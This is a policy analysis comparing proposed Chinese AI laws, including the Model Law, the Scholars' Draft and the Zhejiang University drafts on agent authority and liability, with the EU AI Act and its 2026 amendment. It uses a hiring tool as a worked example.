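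The exclusion for scientific research creates a similar problem. Article 77 requires developers of general-purpose AI, which the draft defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities, to use "value alignment" (training a system to act in line with human values) and to report safety assessments to the regulator. But the draft sets no boundary between research and development, so a laboratory could argue that these requirements did not apply until it had a product.

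The promotion chapter also contains some controls. Builders of computing infrastructure must use "secure and trustworthy" hardware and software (Article 15), which could rule out cheaper or better equipment. If the infrastructure faces serious risk or its operator can no longer run it, the regulator can hand it to another operator (Article 16).

### Criticism and the drafters' answers

Wang and colleagues call the Model Law centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft more flexible and favourable to innovation. The contrast is fair for market entry but not for penalties. Wang and colleagues don't recommend enacting either draft soon. They would start with court interpretations, official guidance, local trials and narrow rules for urgent problems, while a comprehensive law develops gradually.

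Zhang also wants gradual progress, but would begin with a statute and improve it. This partly answers Wang and colleagues, though it does not fully answer Zhi Zhenfeng's worry, in the Legal Daily interview, that a comprehensive law may consist of empty principles. The Scholars' Draft does have some firm rules for particular uses. Courts, government agencies and doctors may use AI decisions only for reference (Articles 69, 70 and 72). Other rules are vaguer. In an emergency, a self-driving car must not treat other road users with "unreasonable" difference (Article 75), which gives its designers little guidance.

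According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), companies object to duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on smaller firms. Scholars who spoke to Caixin said the Zhejiang University draft offers solutions to all three problems.

### The Zhejiang University drafts

Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes released version 1.0 of their draft on 24 September 2026. It has 99 articles, down from 174 in the first version. Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reports that the team visited more than 20 companies and spoke to ministries while also working on two draft regulations for Hangzhou. The draft is still only an expert proposal. Caixin's November report on the NDRC's legislative plans links to the magazine's earlier story about the draft, but the NDRC remarks it reports don't mention the university's work.

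Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's digital law institute, starts from the same idea as the *Twenty-First Century* essay, that a system's ability and cognitive maturity should fit its task. The Zhejiang draft turns this into scales, with four levels of ability, from assistance to autonomous action, and four levels of maturity, based on factors such as accuracy, error correction and how easily a person can take over. Tasks have low, general or high impact. The draft presumes high impact where a task affects areas such as health, liberty, education, jobs or public safety. It bans some uses regardless of level.

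Sun says this differs from simply restricting AI, since a system that performs badly can be given easier work rather than scrapped. A medical system, for example, might read large numbers of scans but leave the difficult diagnoses to doctors. This is an attractive way to combine promotion with control, because a company whose system fails an assessment may still have a product to sell. But measurement is difficult, and someone has to decide which of the scales' 48 possible combinations are acceptable. Sun concedes that the team still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how an assessment should affect liability.

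Version 2.0 followed on 7 November and concentrates on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. Model Law 1.0 and the Scholars' Draft have no specific rules for them. According to Yang Feng (2026) in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, users would specify an agent's task, its powers, how long those powers last and whether it may delegate. The agent could not widen its powers by reinterpreting the task. Li Wenlong, one of the drafters, gives the example of an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants, which may not then order a meal. If the user lets it choose within a budget, though, picking the more expensive meal does not by itself exceed its authority.

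Risky actions such as making bank transfers or deleting important data would need human confirmation or limits the user had set in advance. The companies involved would be liable for a loss according to their fault, their control over the system and their part in causing the loss. The user could complain to the service provider without first finding out whose model or tool had failed. The user could also request relevant records and would normally get an answer within 15 working days.

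The drafters also want agents to work across competing platforms. A food-delivery platform that lets its own agent place orders through an interface could not refuse another company's agent merely because the two companies compete. It could still set conditions on grounds of security, capacity or cost, and a user's consent alone would not entitle an agent to access. The rule would not require platforms without such an interface to open one, which might encourage some to stay closed. Li has proposed separate, voluntary principles for cooperation between platforms.

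## How the Chinese proposals differ from the EU AI Act

Chinese scholars often compare their proposals with the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It applies to anyone who sells AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and most of its duties depend on what a system is for.

### How the EU Act works

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a few practices. Companies may not sell or use systems that harmfully manipulate people or exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, and employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The article also bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, and normally need authorisation first.

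The longest part of the Act deals with high-risk AI systems. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used in areas listed in Annex III, such as education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must manage the system's risks, check the training data, keep technical documents and make sure people can oversee the system. Before selling the system, the provider must show that it complies with the Act.

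The Act's transparency duties cover a wider range of products. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes must carry labels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act imposes almost no duties on most other AI, such as spam filters. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities enforce the Act together.

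The EU AI Act has set separate rules since August 2025 for developers of general-purpose models, which others can adapt to many tasks. These developers must disclose what is in their training data and respect machine-readable opt-outs by copyright owners. They must also notify the AI Office of their most advanced models, according to Xu Zichen and Hu Chunchun (2026) in *欧盟人工智能监管体制研究报告*, a guide to EU rules for Chinese companies.

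The maximum fine under the EU AI Act depends on the breach. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes a newsletter on AI law, gives the current figures in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for failing to mark AI-generated content. The Act sets the second maximum for breaches of its duties for high-risk systems too.

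### The 2026 amendment

The EU amended the Act less than two years after it entered into force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postpones the duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said that technical standards, guidance and some national authorities were not ready, and that companies would have faced much higher costs complying without them.

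They also lightened some duties. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, can submit simpler technical documents. AI in machinery now falls largely under the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that law.

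The same amendment adds to the bans. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that, since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI that makes child sexual abuse material and "nudification", the use of AI to make intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply to a general image generator if the provider has no reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images without much technical work.

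### Aims, risk, release and state support

The Act's aims, as restated in the Omnibus, are to improve the EU's single market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. The two main Chinese drafts are meant to promote development and security, so the stated aims have much in common. The clearest difference is the single market. One of the Act's main purposes is to prevent the 27 member states from passing conflicting laws. Xu and Zhang point out that China, as a unitary state, does not have this problem. One of Europe's best reasons for a single statute therefore does not apply to China, where the overlap is mainly between ministries.

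The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in its text, though the Commission can amend the list. Both Chinese drafts leave regulators to decide which uses are high-risk, so a company can learn more about its own position from the EU text. The Act is also more specific about large models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer, if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Scholars' Draft gives no figure. A company can check whether its model exceeds a fixed number, although that number may soon be out of date.

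The Chinese proposals differ most from the EU Act in what they require before release. The EU Act doesn't require a licence to develop or sell a high-risk system. Makers of Annex III systems generally assess their own compliance, and only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The Act also largely exempts research and development before sale. The Model Law is much stricter for AI on the negative list, because a company would need a licence even to begin research. The Scholars' Draft is lighter than the EU Act before release, since it normally requires only a self-assessment.

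The Chinese drafts offer industry more state support than the EU Act does. The Act mainly provides regulatory sandboxes and help for smaller firms. Companies in each member state must have access to at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027. The Chinese drafts also promise computing power, data, public money and procurement. But the EU funds AI outside the Act. Xu and Hu describe a 2025 strategy called Apply AI, with about €1 billion for uses in fields such as health care, manufacturing and energy. Unlike EU law, the Scholars' Draft gives developers a copyright exception for training that copyright owners cannot opt out of.

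### A tool that ranks job applicants

A tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for private employers is a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, because Annex III covers recruitment. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people, and ranking applicants almost certainly counts as profiling. If the tool also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, it would probably be illegal.

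The Model Law's treatment of a hiring tool depends on a list that nobody has written. The tool would probably not be on it, because the test for inclusion centres on attack and misuse. It is more likely to count as critical AI under the Scholars' Draft, whose definition includes AI with a significant effect on rights such as dignity. An applicant rejected because of sex or ethnicity could certainly complain of an effect on dignity. But the definition doesn't mention employment, and regulators would have to decide whether the effect was significant enough.

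| | EU AI Act | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | High-risk | Depends on the future negative list | Ordinary, unless regulators designate it as critical |
| Before launch | Meet the high-risk requirements; assess compliance; sign a declaration; add the CE mark; register | On the list: a licence before research and before launch. Off the list: no permission needed | The company's own safety assessment |
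| After launch | Keep the declaration for 10 years; monitor the tool | Off the list: register within 10 working days; audit at least every two years | If designated: register within seven working days; assess risks every year |

The EU duties in the table begin on 2 December 2027. If the company has lawfully sold at least one copy by then, it can keep selling the same model without meeting those duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives the company a reason to launch early, although software changes so often that the exemption may not last.

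The company may need data on applicants' ethnicity or health to find out whether the tool discriminates, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The Omnibus lets providers use it to detect and correct bias only if other data would not work and strict safeguards are in place.

Applicants in China already have some protection. Su Kezhen and Shen Wei (2024) note in *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生“布鲁塞尔效应”吗？*, a study of the EU Act's influence abroad, that the Personal Information Protection Law requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and gives people the right to know about such decisions and refuse them. The Zhejiang University draft would go further than the two older drafts in this case, because it presumes that tasks affecting jobs have a high impact. What the company could sell would then depend on how regulators rated the tool's ability and maturity.

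### Does the EU put safety first and China development?

*Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance* (Sun and Yusufu, 2026) describes the European framework as strict and risk-based, and the Chinese approach as giving development and security equal weight. This is a milder contrast than the common summary that the EU puts safety first and China puts development first. Xu and Zhang argue that the EU is cautious because its citizens are mainly customers of foreign AI companies, which gives it more interest in defending itself than in competing.

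The postponement does not fit this account very well. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the Omnibus as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive. The postponement lets employers use hiring tools without the Act's main safeguards for 16 months longer than planned.

But the EU has not simply put development first. Yao Xu, who argued for small steps in China, and He Wenxiang studied the negotiations in Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). They found that the European Parliament and the member states' governments accepted later deadlines and simpler procedures but resisted weaker rules on sensitive data and registration. The final text, which came after their paper, largely matches these findings. It simplifies registration without abolishing it, allows the use of sensitive data only where strictly necessary,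 and adds the nudification ban. The amendment took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal to adoption, which counts against Yao's view that later changes to the Act would be extremely difficult.

The Model Law is the clearest example of a Chinese proposal that is stricter than the EU AI Act. It would require a licence before research, which is a stronger precaution than anything the EU requires for a high-risk system. China's existing rules are also stricter in some respects. For example, they require filing for many generative AI services, which the EU does not require for an ordinary chatbot.

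The Scholars' Draft fits the slogan better because it exempts even the most powerful open-source models. The EU also has exemptions for open-source AI, but high-risk systems and models with systemic risk must still meet their main duties. For a large company, however, the draft's maximum fine of 5% of turnover is higher than the 3% the EU sets for most breaches.

A single scale from safety to development does not describe either the EU or the Chinese approach well, partly because "safety" means different things in each. The EU Act mostly addresses people's health and rights, while the Chinese word *anquan* also covers national security, and Chinese filing rules apply to services that could sway public opinion. A government can also be strict about chatbots and relaxed about hiring tools, or the reverse.

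### What Chinese scholars would borrow and reject

Xu and Zhang would keep the EU's idea of grading risk but drop its fixed grades. They would judge each use by how many people it affects, how mature the technology is, how likely accidents are, and how serious the harm could be. Self-driving cars could start as high-risk and move to a lower grade as the technology and roads improve. Xu and Zhang make the same argument about job assessment, which they think the EU may hold back by labelling it high-risk from the start.

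This works better for cars than for hiring. Experience can make accidents rarer, but if more employers adopt the same biased tool, the applicants it wrongly rejects have fewer places to apply. The EU's grades are also less fixed than Xu and Zhang suggest, because the Commission can revise the list. They fear that the ban on subliminal manipulation could catch ordinary recommendations on apps such as Douyin and Taobao. This seems exaggerated, because the ban applies only to manipulation that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

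They would also borrow regulatory sandboxes, starting with industries where AI is already mature, because companies know more than regulators about the risks of their own products and a sandbox encourages them to share what they know. Xu and Zhang write that companies in a sandbox escape responsibility for damage because they are exempt from administrative penalties, but Su and Shen note that companies remain liable for harm to third parties. Xu and Zhang also worry that companies might use their knowledge to bend the rules in their own favour, so they want independent auditors to check compliance.

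Xu and Zhang's position on foreign companies is harder to defend, because they criticise the EU Act's reach beyond Europe as protectionist and harmful to international cooperation but want China's law to reach abroad too. It would cover AI activity abroad that affects, or might affect, China's national interest, the public interest or individual rights. They also want China to block other countries' attempts to apply their own laws in this way. China's law could reach further than the EU Act, which requires a link to the EU market or the use of a system's output in the EU.

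Su and Shen doubt that the AI Act will repeat the GDPR's success in producing a "Brussels effect". This is the spread of EU rules to other countries because global companies find it easier to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. But companies can often offer different versions of a digital service in different places, and the EU lags in AI technology. In 2022, private investment in AI was $47.4 billion in the United States and $13.4 billion in China, and the EU was behind both.

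Su and Shen want China to try for its own Brussels effect, with a basic law on common principles and duties, and strict special rules for widely used systems. They say the basic law should not restrict research too harshly, which seems to rule out the Model Law's research licences. Their plan relies partly on the size of China's market, but Xu and Zhang reject European strictness partly because they think China's internal market is too small to support it. Su and Shen are more convincing here, as China has about three times as many people as the EU, even if Europeans spend more per head.

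Critics also object to the Act's cost. Su and Shen cite an estimate that it would reduce AI investment in Europe by nearly 20% and cost €31 billion over five years, but note that other economists dispute this because companies that already follow good practice would need to spend less. Xu and Hu quote Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the trade group DigitalEurope, who warned that companies would hire lawyers instead of AI engineers. Both predictions concern duties that mostly do not apply yet, and a trade group has an interest in making such predictions.

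Sun and Yusufu suggest compulsory liability insurance for high-risk systems and cite the EU Act as a model, although the Act does not require providers to buy it.

Xu and Hu's doubts about enforcement have proved more accurate. They worry that member states will struggle to pay for enforcement and will apply the Act differently, and delays in setting up national authorities were one reason for the postponement. European companies were still waiting for technical standards two years after the Act entered into force. A Chinese law that left its most important details to regulators could run into similar delays.
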